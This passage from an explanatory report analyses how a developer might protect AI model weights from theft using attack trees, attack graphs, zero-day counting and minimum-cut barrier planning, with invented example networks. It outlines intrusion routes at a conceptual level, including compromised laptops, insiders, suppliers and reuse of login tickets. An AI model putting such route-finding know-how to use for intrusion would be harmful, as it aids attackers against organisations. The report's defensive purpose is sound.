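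Nobody could easily supply such counts for the theft of a leading developer's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. This doesn't show that the probability is low, since a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet.

Small errors in the probability of each step also lead to large errors in the combined result. If each step in the invented example had a chance of 0.4 rather than 0.5, one route would succeed with probability 0.064 and at least one of ten independent routes with probability 0.48. At 0.6, the figures would be 0.22 and 0.91. A single RAND score of 3 covers the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6. Even if the scores measured the right thing, an analyst who started with a score of 3 for every step could justify any figure from 0.48 to 0.91 for the ten routes.

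Murray and colleagues considered using attack trees to model how AI might help cybercriminals and spies, but decided against it. Any one network would represent a whole class of targets poorly, and data on specific networks are sparse. They also thought experts might be unable to supply all the estimates a tree would need, particularly once dependencies were included.

Murray and colleagues' models work at a coarser level. They divide an attack into broad tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through the network, and ask experts for one probability covering every use of a tactic during the attack. The attack succeeds only if every included tactic does. Using one probability per tactic removes some of the dependence between repeated steps, since the expert is supposed to take it into account, but it also hides which combination of weaknesses made the route possible. Murray and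 colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

A tree can also be incomplete. Schneier suggests giving it to other people over several months so they can add what the first analyst missed, and accepts that someone may still have forgotten an attack. The estimated total probability will be too low if the tree omits a route and too high if it omits a barrier. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* identifies the expert's assumptions as a persistent weakness of hand-built models.

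For these reasons, an attack tree's structure is more reliable than its final probability. An analyst can often establish that ten routes share a step, or that an insider can replace the hardest part of a remote attack, without knowing any of the probabilities to within a factor of two.

### More routes and longer routes

An extra route can raise the intruder's chance of success and won't lower it, provided that trying it doesn't give him away, but an extra required step lowers that chance unless the step is certain to succeed. For example, adding a fourth step with a 0.5 chance of success would cut the chance for the single invented route from 0.125 to about 0.06.

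Intruders still choose long routes because several easy steps can be more likely to succeed than one hard step. If a direct attack on the weight store has a 0.1 chance of success, the three-step route through the laptop is slightly better at 0.125, and much better if the intruder can retry each step without being detected.

Wang and colleagues measure both effects on one scale. They give each step a "resistance" for the effort it takes, add the resistances along each route, and combine alternative routes like electrical resistors in parallel. In their example, which uses illustrative values, three routes have resistances of 13, 16 and 23. The whole network has a resistance of 11.9, lower than that of the easiest route, because the other two routes give the attacker more chances. If the routes had no steps in common, the figure would be about 5.5. The minimum-cost rule would give 13 because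 it ignores the two harder routes, which makes sense only if the attacker is sure that the easiest one will work.

Where a defender puts a new barrier therefore matters more than how many steps it adds to any one route. In the invented case of ten independent routes, a barrier that stops half of all attempts lowers the intruder's total chance of success from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is on only one route. If he has to pass it on every route, the total falls to 0.37. But if he can try that shared barrier five times without anyone noticing, the total rises back to 0.71.

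## Attack graphs and how they find combined routes

An attack tree contains only the branches its author thought of. An attack graph maps the states an intruder can reach and the actions that lead from one to the next. A program can build the graph from an analyst's list of the computers on the network, which of them can connect to which, what flaws each one has, and what an intruder gains from each kind of attack. The program works out every sequence of steps that leads from the outside to the goal, so it may find combinations that the security team has never considered.

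Security testers originally drew attack graphs by hand, often on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards. Jha, Sheyner and Wing considered this manual work tedious, error-prone and impractical for graphs of more than a hundred nodes. Their 2002 paper, *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, described a way to automate it.

### A network with two computers

Their example is a small network with two computers. One of them runs a database, and the intruder wants full control of it. An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic between the internet and both computers, but not the traffic between the two. The intruder can do four things:

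- take over a computer through a flaw in its remote login service
- misuse a computer's file transfer service so that it trusts logins from other machines
- log in to a computer that trusts the machine he is using, which gives him an ordinary user's access
- exploit a flaw in a local program to turn ordinary access into full control

Each action has preconditions and effects. To log in through trust, for example, the intruder needs access to a machine that the target trusts and can communicate with. The effect is ordinary access to the target. Regular users log in this way every day without exploiting a software flaw, so a list of flaws would leave this action out. A *state* records everything relevant at one moment, including which services are running, which machines trust each other, what access the intruder has and whether he has set off an alarm.

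The database computer doesn't run the remote login service, so the intruder can't take it over in one step. He can attack it from outside with the other three actions, but the detection system will notice the login. To avoid detection, he can first take over the other computer, using a variant of the attack that the system misses, and carry out the same three actions from there. This route is one step longer and passes through a computer that holds nothing he wants, but it keeps the login off the monitored connection.

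Jha and colleagues found such routes with a *model checker*, a program that tests whether a design can ever enter a forbidden state and, if it can, produces a sequence of events that leads there. Here the forbidden state is one in which the intruder has full control of the database computer and nobody has detected him, so every such sequence is a successful attack. An ordinary model checker stops after finding one sequence, but Jha and colleagues modified theirs to keep every state that the intruder can reach and from which he can still achieve his goal, along with the actions that connect these states.

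They proved that the resulting graph contains every successful attack the model allows and no irrelevant states. The proof applies only to the model, so if the analyst has left out a flaw or a connection, the graph will lack every route that depends on it.

### Ignoring the order of the steps

These graphs grow very quickly. Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, report that the tool ran for about five seconds on the two-computer network and found 101 reachable states. After they added two computers, four kinds of attack and several flaws, the graph grew to 5,948 states and 68,364 connections, and took two hours to build. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried the same tool on ten computers with five flaws each and got a graph with 10 million connections.

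Much of this growth comes from recording the same steps in different orders, even though the order usually doesn't matter. If an intruder can exploit ten flaws independently, there are more than 3.6 million orders in which to do so. Together, those orders pass through 1,024 different states, one for each possible set of exploited flaws.

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002) avoids the problem by assuming that an intruder never loses access he has gained. The order of independent steps then makes no difference, and the program only has to record what access he can get and what each kind of access depends on. The computation still increases with the size of the network, but no longer exponentially.

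The assumption is reasonable for finding out what an intruder could eventually reach, but less suitable for a long campaign against an alert defender, who may change the stolen password or disconnect the infected laptop before the intruder uses it.

MulVAL, one of the best-known attack graph tools, also makes this assumption. It combines facts about a network with general rules about attacks (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005). Scanning software supplies most of the facts about each computer's programs, settings and known flaws, and firewall management software can supply the permitted connections. The administrator adds the user accounts, the location of important data and a policy on who may access it.

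In plain words, three of the rules are:

- If a program has a flaw that allows a remote takeover and the intruder can reach that program over the network, he can run code with the program's privileges.
- If he can run code on one computer, he can reach every other computer that the network lets it connect to.
- If he can alter a user's program files, he can gain that user's access, because the user may run the altered programs.

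MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to them, and repeats until it finds nothing new. It then compares the access an intruder could gain with the access the policy permits.

In one of Ou and colleagues' examples, a web server and a file server each have a flaw, and the workstations, which hold confidential project plans, have none. The intruder takes over the web server, which is allowed to connect to the file server, then takes over the file server and alters programs that the workstations load from it. When somebody runs one of those programs on a workstation, the intruder can reach the plans. A list of flaws sorted by computer would show none on the workstations, even though the flaws on the two servers expose the plans.

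Ou and colleagues also tried MulVAL on part of a real network with about 700 users. The workstations had four known flaws. One let an outsider in, and the other three were useful only to somebody who already had access to the machines. The administrators fixed the first and could leave the others, because fixing those would have required restarting computers that often ran for months at a time.

This saved them some trouble, but it depended on trusting everyone with an account. A bribed employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, could have used any of the three remaining flaws. The same list of flaws can therefore produce very different graphs, depending on what the analyst assumes about people.

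MulVAL was also fast, taking about 16 seconds on a 2005 desktop computer to analyze a synthetic network of 2,000 computers, not counting the scans. The first version could still run into exponential growth when it listed complete routes, which happened on a real network of only 20 machines. Ou, Boyer and McQueen solved this by storing each fact once and linking it to the facts it depends on. Their tool could build graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines. They call the resulting graph a special case of Schneier's attack tree. A rule works like an AND node because all its conditions must hold, and a fact works like an OR node because any one of several rules can establish it.

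### Adding probabilities

A graph of possible routes doesn't distinguish a route that nearly always works from one that nearly always fails. Jha and colleagues handle this by giving some actions probabilities and calculating a value *V* for each state, equal to the intruder's chance of reaching the goal from there. The goal itself has a value of 1. The values of the other states follow from two rules:

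V(state) = the highest V among the next states, if the intruder chooses what happens

V(state) = the average V of the next states, weighted by their probabilities, if chance decides

The program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. Analysts don't need a probability for every action. Where one is missing, the method assumes the outcome that is best for the intruder, so the result is a worst case for the defender.

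For the two-computer network, Jha and colleagues made up a probability that each action would escape detection on a monitored connection or computer. These were 0.2 for the remote login flaw, 0.5 for the file transfer trick, 0.05 for the trusted login and 0.8 for the local flaw. The intruder's best plan is to go through the other computer. Only the first step of that route crosses a monitored connection, so the chance of taking the database undetected is 0.2.

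Installing detection software on the database computer lowers the attacker's chance of success to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Monitoring the connection between the two computers instead lowers it to 0.025. With the monitor in place, the longer route has a 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005 chance of working, so the attacker does better by attacking the database computer directly from outside, which has a 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 chance. An analyst who looked only at the original route would estimate the attacker's chance at 0.005, a fifth of the correct figure.

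### An invented developer's network

The same approach applies to a developer that wants to protect its model weights. The network and probabilities below are invented. The identity system checks who people are and decides what they can open. The research cluster is the group of linked computers on which the developer trains and runs its models. Each probability is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the intruder has reached the step's starting point.

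| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Outside to an employee's laptop | 0.6 |
| Laptop to the identity system | 0.5 |
| Outside to the office (physical entry) | 0.2 |
| Office to the identity system | 0.5 |
| Identity system to the research cluster | 0.6 |
| Outside to a supplier | 0.3 |
| Supplier to the research cluster | 0.4 |
| Research cluster to the weights | 0.5 |

There are three complete routes:

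- Through the laptop: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09
- Through the supplier: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06
- Through the office: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03

An intruder who has to give up after his first failure should choose the laptop and has a 0.09 chance of getting the weights. Now suppose that he can try every step once and that failed attempts don't alert anyone. He can reach the identity system from either the laptop or the office:

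1 − (1 − 0.6 × 0.5)(1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37

He can reach the research cluster from either the identity system or the supplier:

1 − (1 − 0.37 × 0.6)(1 − 0.3 × 0.4) = 1 − 0.778 × 0.88 ≈ 0.315

He then still has to get from the cluster to the weights:

0.315 × 0.5 ≈ 0.158

The attacker's chance of success across the whole network is therefore about 0.158, which is 75 percent higher than on the best single route. Treating the three routes as independent would give 1 − 0.91 × 0.94 × 0.97 ≈ 0.170, which is too high because the routes share steps.

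Working through the graph place by place gives the right answer here because the routes that meet at any point share no earlier steps. If the laptop also gave access to the supplier, both ways into the cluster would depend on the laptop, and the formula would overstate the attacker's chances. The analyst would have to calculate the result once with the laptop compromised and once without, then weight the results by 0.6 and 0.4.

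### Counting unknown flaws

Both the model checker and MulVAL start from flaws that somebody has described. Wang and colleagues based their measure of network resistance on a tool that could model more than 37,000 known flaws, but even a catalogue of that size can't include a zero-day.

MulVAL can partly compensate by testing hypothetical flaws. The analyst specifies that one program has an undiscovered flaw, and MulVAL checks whether an intruder could then violate the policy. It repeats this for every program, or for every pair of programs. On a synthetic network with 1,000 computers and 20 kinds of program, Ou and colleagues found that testing single flaws took 12 seconds and testing pairs took 273 seconds. The time rises steeply with the number of flaws assumed at once, but the analysis doesn't need to be fast.

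Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) turned a similar idea into a measure called *k-zero-day safety*. It doesn't estimate how likely an unknown flaw is, which they thought might be impossible to measure. It counts how many different unknown flaws an intruder would need on the route that requires the fewest:

k = the smallest number of distinct zero-days on any route to the goal

*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with two computers that run the same remote login program. The first accepts logins from anywhere. The second is the target, and the firewall blocks outside connections to it. Neither has a known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph contains no routes and the network appears secure. But an intruder with one zero-day in the login program could use it on the first computer, then again from there on the second. The route has two steps but needs only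 one unknown flaw, so k is 1.

The administrator can restrict logins on the first computer to a list of approved addresses. The intruder then needs a second zero-day, such as one that bypasses the restriction, so k rises to 2. An ordinary attack graph doesn't show this benefit because it contains no routes before or after the change.

To build these graphs, Wang and colleagues assume that every service that accepts connections has an unknown flaw, or zero-day. An intruder can exploit this flaw if he can connect to the service from a machine he already has access to. Doing so gives him the service's privileges, though he may need another zero-day to extend them.

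Suppose every step in the invented developer's network except entering the office requires a different zero-day. The laptop route needs four, and the office and supplier routes need three each, so k is 3. It falls to 2 if the supplier and the cluster run the same vulnerable software, and to 1 if the intruder recruits someone who can already use the cluster.

A developer therefore scores better on this measure by using different software at different barriers, which a count of steps wouldn't reflect. The measure is also fairly easy to compare with an attacker's resources. RAND distinguishes attackers with two zero-days from those with fifty. A k of 3 would keep out an attacker with two if they had no other way in. It would probably do much less against an attacker with fifty, although those zero-days would only help if at least one affected the developer's software.

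However, k counts every zero-day equally, whether it affects a neglected media program or a carefully tested security product. It also leaves out the difficulty of the other steps. Stolen passwords, bribes and known flaws, such as the long-patched one in the LastPass case, add nothing to k, so a route that uses only these has a k of zero, however difficult the bribe.

The exact value of k is also hard to calculate. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the general problem is intractable and that the original method needs a complete attack graph to begin with.

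### People, buildings and old inventories

Most attack graph software was designed for flaws in computers. MulVAL's users can label an employee as likely to fall for a malicious email, but RAND's category of human intelligence covers much more than that. An analyst can add a bribe or a burglary by hand, as in the invented network, but no scanner will report which employees have debts or which doors don't close properly.

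The early version of MulVAL also had rules for software flaws that give an intruder control of a program, but none for flaws that only leak information, because the vulnerability databases didn't describe precisely what would leak. Such leaks matter a great deal for theft. If a flaw exposed a password or part of a weight file without giving the intruder control of anything, no route in the graph would have used it.

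These omissions can change the result a lot. If the invented developer's security team scanned only its own computers, its graph would lack the office and the supplier, leaving only the laptop route. The team would then put the chance of theft at 0.09 when it is 0.158.

Even a developer's data about its own computers can be incomplete or out of date. Ou and colleagues tested their scanner on an international research network. They selected 47 computers, managed to install the scanner on 33, and received results from 29 in the 15 minutes before they ended the test. They recommended that each computer send a new report periodically or whenever its settings change. Researchers at an AI company may add machines, accounts and copies of data every day, so an old inventory could miss a forgotten copy of the weights.

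### A test against human attackers

*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared one tool's predictions with actual attacks. Researchers had been generating attack graphs for more than a decade by then, but Sommestad and Sandström knew of no earlier test of this kind.

Sommestad and Sandström used 199 virtual machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations. Scripts imitated office workers by sending emails, browsing websites and opening every attachment they received. Two teams of Swedish defence specialists had 48 hours to break in and find hidden keys, using only publicly available tools. The researchers gave MulVAL the network's actual configuration and the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner, and had it predict which machines an attacker could gain full control of.

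| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Fully compromised by the teams | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

MulVAL's predictions were worse than random selection. The teams compromised 40 of the 199 machines, so 80 machines picked at random would have included about 16 of them, but the 80 that MulVAL predicted included 6.

The attackers compromised 34 machines that MulVAL predicted were safe. These are stronger evidence against it than the 74 machines that it predicted would be compromised but weren't. The teams had only two days and may have overlooked a route or spent their time elsewhere, so those 74 may still have been vulnerable.

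In all 34 cases, the teams used a flaw that the scanner had missed. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL predicted only 7 of the 34. It missed the other 27 because it modelled remote attacks as giving the intruder only limited access, while these flaws gave full control. After they corrected that as well, it predicted all 40 successful attacks. It also predicted all 40 when they counted limited access as success, but then it labelled most of the machines that the teams had failed to compromise as vulnerable too.

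The graph's logic therefore seems to have been sound, and the errors came from the tool's input and how the tool interpreted it. The assumption about access is fairly easy to correct. Missed flaws are a more lasting problem, and Sommestad and Sandström cite earlier research in which scanners found only about half of the flaws in a network. Their test was also easier than real life in one respect, because they took the network's layout from the files used to create it and so had a perfect inventory.

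The exercise took place in 2012 on badly patched machines with unusually gullible users, so its percentages don't apply to an AI developer today. A state agency would also have zero-day exploits and far more time than the exercise's two days. Still, the pattern of errors suggests that a route in an attack graph is a good reason to investigate, and that finding no route is poor evidence of safety.

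There may also be too many routes to check individually. For these 199 machines, MulVAL's graph contained 495,360 routes of up to 60 steps, unranked by priority.

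## Minimum cuts and the cheapest set of barriers

The routes in an attack graph share steps, so even if there are hundreds of thousands of them, a defender may be able to close them all with a few barriers. A *cut* is a set of steps that, when blocked, leaves no complete route to the goal, and the *minimum cut* is the cheapest such set to block.

To find the cheapest set of barriers for the invented developer's network, an analyst needs the cost of blocking each step completely. The costs below, like the probabilities, are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

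| Step | Chance of success | Cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Outside to an employee's laptop | 0.6 | 3 |
| Laptop to the identity system | 0.5 | 4 |
| Outside to the office | 0.2 | 4 |
| Office to the identity system | 0.5 | 2 |
| Identity system to the research cluster | 0.6 | 6 |
| Outside to a supplier | 0.3 | 4 |
| Supplier to the research cluster | 0.4 | 3 |
| Research cluster to the weights | 0.5 | 7 |

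All three routes end with the step from the cluster to the weights, so blocking that step closes all of them. This costs 7, more than blocking any other single step, but it is still the minimum cut. The next cheapest cut costs 8 and needs three barriers: outside to laptop, office to identity system, and supplier to cluster.

### Flows and cuts

With eight steps, an analyst can compare the cuts by hand. For larger networks, the analyst can prove that no cheaper cut exists by treating the steps as one-way pipes running from the outside to the weights. Each pipe can carry as many units of water as its step costs to block. Three units can flow through the laptop, three through the supplier and one through the office, which fills the last pipe. All seven units have to cross every cut, so no cut costs less than 7.

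This argument shows only that the largest flow can't exceed the capacity of the minimum cut. Ford and Fulkerson, in *Maximal Flow Through a Network* (1956), proved that the two are always equal, which is now called the max-flow min-cut theorem. Their proof starts with the connections that are full in every maximum flow. If these didn't cut the network, there would be a route on which each connection has spare capacity in at least one maximum flow. The average of those flows would also be a maximum flow, but it would have spare capacity along the whole route and could carry more, which is a contradiction. The full connections must therefore form a cut. Ford and Fulkerson then chose from them a smaller cut that each unit of flow crosses exactly once, so its total capacity equals the flow.

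According to *Maximum Flows and Minimum Cuts*, Ford and Fulkerson observed in 1955 that the theorem also holds for one-way connections, like those in an attack graph. It also covers an intruder with several starting points, or a developer with several copies of the weights, as long as any starting point may lead to any copy. It can fail when each starting point has its own destination. In Ford and Fulkerson's example, the minimum cut has a value of 4 and the maximum flow is 3.

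The minimum cut problem came from people who wanted to cut a network. *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems* (Schrijver, 2001) describes a secret 1955 report for the US Air Force by T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross, which the Pentagon declassified in 1999 at Schrijver's request. Harris and Ross wanted the easiest way to interrupt the railways between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. They found a flow of 163,000 tons and a cut with the same capacity, so no flow could be larger and no cut could be smaller. They also criticised specialists who treated a railway network as a collection of separate through lines, because traffic may still get through by other routes after every one of those lines is out of action. A security team that deals with each known attack route separately makes much the same mistake.

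### Adding one step

Suppose the analyst now learns that someone inside the office could steal a storage device with a copy of the weights on it. This adds a direct step from the office to the weights, with a 0.05 chance of success and a blocking cost of 4.

Blocking the last step from the cluster no longer closes every route. Guarding both entrances to the weights costs 7 + 4 = 11. The new minimum cut costs 10 and consists of three early barriers:

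- outside to laptop, 3
- supplier to cluster, 3
- outside to office, 4

The flow confirms this, with three units going through the laptop, three through the supplier, and four through the office straight to the weights. None of the three barriers in the new cut was worth building on its own before, and the barrier that used to be sufficient is no longer included. A step with a one-in-twenty chance of success changed the whole plan because a cut has to close unlikely routes as well as likely ones.

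The difference between 10 and 11 is also too small to rely on. If keeping intruders off the laptops cost 5 instead of 3, guarding both entrances to the weights would be as cheap as any other cut. A cost of 3 is hard to believe anyway, since a real developer has many laptops and employees take them home.

### When one measure blocks several steps

The flow calculation assumes that the developer pays to block each step separately, but a single measure often blocks several steps. Suppose that requiring a physical security key for every login to the research cluster costs 5 and closes both ways into it, from the identity system and from the supplier. Blocking those two steps separately would cost 6 + 3 = 9. Requiring the key and protecting the storage devices, which costs 4, closes every route for 5 + 4 = 9, less than the minimum of 10 given by the flow calculation.

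Computers can find ordinary minimum cuts quickly even in large networks, but the problem becomes much harder when measures overlap. Jha and colleagues showed this by listing the set of attacks used in each complete route. To make the network safe, the defender has to remove at least one attack from every set. Finding the smallest selection that does so is the *minimum hitting set* problem, which is NP-hard, like the calculation for attack trees with repeated actions.

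When there are only a few routes, it is easy to see which attacks to remove. If one route uses attacks 1 and 2, another uses 2 and 3, and a third uses only 2, then removing attack 2 closes all three. But even a short attack graph can contain very many different sets of attacks. If an intruder passes through 20 stages and can use or avoid a particular attack at each, there are more than a million possible combinations.

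Jha and colleagues first look for a small set of attacks whose removal makes the network safe, then for a small set of measures that removes those attacks. This can miss the smallest set of measures, because one measure may remove a set of three attacks, while a smaller set of two needs a separate measure for each.

Checking whether a proposed set of measures stops an attacker from reaching the goal is much easier than finding the cheapest set that does. The analyst deletes every step the measures would block and sees whether the goal is still reachable, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. A security team can therefore test its plan even when it cannot feasibly prove that the plan is the cheapest.

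Jha and colleagues offer a *greedy algorithm* for finding a good plan. It picks the attack that appears in the most routes, removes those routes, and repeats until none remain. This can select more attacks than necessary. Suppose there are six routes. Attack A appears in routes 1 to 4, attack B in 1, 3 and 5, and attack C in 2, 4 and 6. The algorithm picks A first because it appears in four routes, then has to pick both B and C to remove routes 5 and 6. B and C alone would have removed all six.

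There is a limit to how badly the algorithm can do. If no attack appears in more than *d* sets, its answer is at most H(d) times as large as the smallest possible one, where

H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

For d = 10 this is about 2.9, and for d = 1,000 about 7.5. These are worst cases, but a result with seven times as many protections as necessary would be of little help to a developer. Jha and colleagues can also count the sets quickly only if the graph has no loops and no route uses the same attack twice. In *Critical Attacks Set Identification in Attack Graphs for Computer and SCADA/ICS Networks* (2023), Al Ghazo and Kumar object that real attack graphs generally don't meet the second condition.

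Al Ghazo and Kumar's method merges states when an intruder can move between them in both directions, then works backwards from the goal one layer at a time. Each layer gives a possible cut, and the method keeps the one with the fewest attacks. They tested it on a model of a water treatment testbed with 12 devices, 96 possible attacks and 150 attack sequences. It took 15 seconds to find three attacks that, if blocked, would stop every sequence. A slower method, which they call exact, also found a cut of three attacks but took 18 minutes. A competing approximation took 16 seconds and found a cut of four.

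The three attacks that the program chose to block, out of 96, were each on one of the three machines that the intruder was trying to control, so it had in effect recommended guarding the targets. This is good advice if the targets are few and known, but a developer with forgotten copies of its weights can't assume that. The method also considers only cuts that follow its layers, so it may miss the best answer elsewhere despite its success on two small examples. It treats every attack as equally expensive to block, although Al Ghazo and Kumar note that an analyst could add up costs instead.

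### Conditions the defender controls

Some conditions in an attack graph result from earlier steps, so a defender can't directly prevent them. For example, if an intruder has an administrator's password, the developer can cancel it, but the intruder may get another one in a different way. By contrast, "a password is enough to log in" is a starting condition, which the developer chose and can change.

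Noel and colleagues (2003) search only among such starting conditions. Their method traces the intruder's goal back through the graph until it depends only on starting conditions, then looks for the cheapest changes that make the goal impossible. Dewri, Poolsappasit and colleagues (2007), in *Optimal Security Hardening Using Multi-objective Optimization on Attack Tree Models of Networks*, explain that the search is limited to starting conditions because only these are under the defender's strict control.

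As an illustration, take five conditions at an invented developer:

- *p*: employees can log in with only a password
- *a*: ordinary computers store administrators' credentials
- *b*: outsiders can get into the office
- *s*: a supplier has a standing account on the research cluster
- *d*: the office contains unencrypted storage devices with the weights on them

Theft is possible if:

(p and a) or (b and a) or s or (b and d)

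The developer has to remove *s*, since the supplier's account is enough by itself. It can then remove *p* and *b*, or *a* and *d*, or *a* and *b*. Removing any one of these pairs along with *s* makes the whole expression false, so the developer picks the cheapest option and would gain nothing by removing all five.

This is practical because the answer is a list of changes somebody can make. Dewri and colleagues add that an intruder may get around a measure at an intermediate step by taking another path. That is true of a single measure, but a complete cut blocks every path in the graph, wherever its barriers are. Both methods fail in the same way if the graph is missing a path that an intruder could take.

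"Strict control" is also optimistic for the more capable attackers. A developer can end a supplier's account, but it can't control whether an employee has debts or whether its operating system contains a flaw that only the attacker has found. The analyst has to treat the employee's disloyalty or the unknown flaw as a condition that may already be true, and look for a cut among the remaining conditions.

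### Closing every route or lowering the risk

The developer may not be able to afford a complete cut, or may not need one. In the network with the storage device, an intruder who can try every step once without raising an alarm gets the weights with probability 0.165. The table shows how some choices of barrier would change that probability. In the third column, the barriers are perfect. In the last, each barrier independently lets through one in ten of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

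| Steps blocked | Cost | Chance of theft, perfect barriers | Chance of theft, imperfect barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Outside to laptop | 3 | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| Outside to laptop; supplier to cluster | 6 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| Cluster to weights | 7 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Three early barriers (the minimum cut) | 10 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Both entrances to the weights | 11 | 0 | 0.017 |
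| All five barriers from the previous two rows | 21 | 0 | 0.002 |

Blocking only the step from the cluster to the weights is no longer a cut, but a perfect barrier there removes 94 percent of the risk. The remaining risk comes from the route through the office, at 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Closing that route as well costs 3 more with the early barriers, or 4 more with a guard on the storage devices. Whether this is worth the money depends on how bad the theft would be, which the cut calculation does not include.

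Dewri and colleagues studied this kind of choice on a hypothetical network of four machines, with six attack scenarios and 19 possible security measures, which can be combined in more than half a million ways. They scored each combination on its cost and on the damage an intruder could still do. They then used an *evolutionary algorithm*, which repeatedly mixes and alters the better candidates, to find combinations that couldn't improve on one score without getting worse on the other.

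They then added a requirement that the damage must not rise if any one measure fails. Of the combinations they had found earlier, only doing nothing met it. The others had no redundancy, as one would expect, because an optimisation that treats every barrier as perfect removes any spare ones to save money.

With the new requirement, reducing the damage score from 58.8 to zero cost 26 units. A combination of four measures, placed at several points along the attack scenarios, cost 12 units and reduced the score to 13.5. Dewri and colleagues thought this the most sensible choice, since it gave 77 percent of the benefit for less than half the cost. The scores are relative and depend on the researchers' assumptions, so they are of little use for deciding what a real organisation should spend.

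Partial protection also suits that example better than it suits model weights. The damage score counts harm at each machine along the way, so stopping an intruder halfway prevents much of the damage. In weight theft, nearly all the harm comes from reaching the weights themselves, and little from getting into a laptop on the way. Reducing the chance of complete theft is therefore probably the better goal for a developer.

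### Intruders who change their plans

A single perfect barrier at the cluster leaves an estimated 0.01 probability of theft through the office, a route few intruders would bother with while the laptop route was open. Once the laptop route is closed, the office is the only way left, and a well-funded intruder will put more effort into it. If he recruits a cleaner, and this raises the two chances from 0.2 and 0.05 to 0.8 and 0.25, the probability of theft becomes 0.2, which is higher than the original estimate for the network with no barriers.

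Jha and colleagues account for part of this, since their intruder always picks the best option still open to him. But he picks from a fixed list with fixed probabilities, and he doesn't recruit anyone, buy a new exploit or find a supplier that the analyst overlooked. Dewri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: their model ignores what an attack costs the attacker. They also note that administrators may have to revise their choices as conditions change.

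A developer worried mainly about criminals might reasonably accept the 0.01 probability, because criminals can rob other companies instead. The leading state agencies already employ people who recruit insiders and enter buildings, so I would not trust an estimate against them that is low because nobody has tried very hard.

### The case for two independent layers

A complete cut works regardless of those probabilities, provided its barriers hold. If each barrier fails one time in ten, the chance of theft is 0.019 with the minimum cut and 0.017 with barriers at both entrances to the weights. Building both sets costs 21, the lowest cost of putting at least two barriers on every route, and reduces the chance to about 0.002. The early barriers alone would match that only if each failed just one time in a hundred. It is hard to see how anyone could establish such a low failure rate against a state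 agency, so two fairly good layers are probably a more realistic aim than a single excellent one.

The two layers also protect against different mistakes in the graph. If the analyst has overlooked a way into the cluster, such as a second supplier, the early barriers won't block it, but the intruder still has to get past the guard on the weights. If the analyst has overlooked a copy of the weights, the late barriers won't protect it, but the early ones may keep the intruder from reaching it. Sommestad and Sandström found that missing flaws caused most of their tool's errors, so this protection may matter more than the improvement in the table.

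Repeated attempts weaken both layers if the barriers fail at random. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting past a barrier, an intruder who can make five unnoticed attempts at each barrier has about a 41 percent chance of getting past one and about a 17 percent chance of getting past two in a row. If a barrier fails only when a particular flaw exists, repeating the same attempt doesn't help, and the intruder needs a different method.

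The calculation for two layers multiplies their failure rates, so it is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose all five barriers rely on the same login software, and one time in ten the intruder can exploit a flaw that disables it. The chance of theft is then 0.1 × 0.165, or about 0.017, and the developer has paid 21 for roughly the protection it could have bought for 11. RAND requires the layers to be independent to prevent this. An ordinary attack graph shows the problem only if the analyst has recorded which barriers share software, administrators or suppliers.

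## Choke points measured in real networks and built around weights

A *choke point* is a step or system that many or all routes must pass through. The invented developer's network has one only because somebody drew it that way, and a few barriers will protect a real network only if its routes are concentrated too. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, measured how concentrated the routes were at one organisation with nearly 200,000 computers and more than 90,000 accounts. All three worked for Microsoft, whose software many large organisations use, though their main finding does not favour the company. They studied only one organisation because the data would show an attacker how to break into it, which probably also explains why outsiders see so few measurements of this kind.

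### How one login leads to another

After the initial break-in, an intruder can follow the routes measured in the study without exploiting any software flaws. When an employee logs in to a computer, it stores a digital ticket that lets it act on her behalf, so she doesn't have to retype her password for every shared file. Kerberos, the login service in the study's examples, works this way, as does Microsoft's Active Directory, which relies on Kerberos and which many firms use to manage accounts. An intruder who controls the computer can use the ticket to impersonate her. If she administers other computers, he can take those over, use the tickets of anyone logged in there, and repeat the process.

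Dunagan and colleagues built an attack graph from 8.5 days of records in March 2007. It had about 4.5 million connections between computers, accounts and groups of accounts, each meaning that whoever controls one can control the other. They picked 1,000 computers at random from those somebody had logged in to during that period. An intruder who controlled any one of 981 of these could have taken over more than 1,000 others, so even a computer that held nothing of value was worth breaking into.

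The researchers also tested the case where many of those logins end before the intruder arrives. They assumed that every ticket disappears immediately after the login and that no login happens twice. An intruder starting from the median computer could still take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

The connections were very unevenly distributed. About 30,000 accounts logged in to only one computer each, while a few logged in to a great many. Some computers gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members, and a few powerful accounts ran automated scripts on large numbers of machines.

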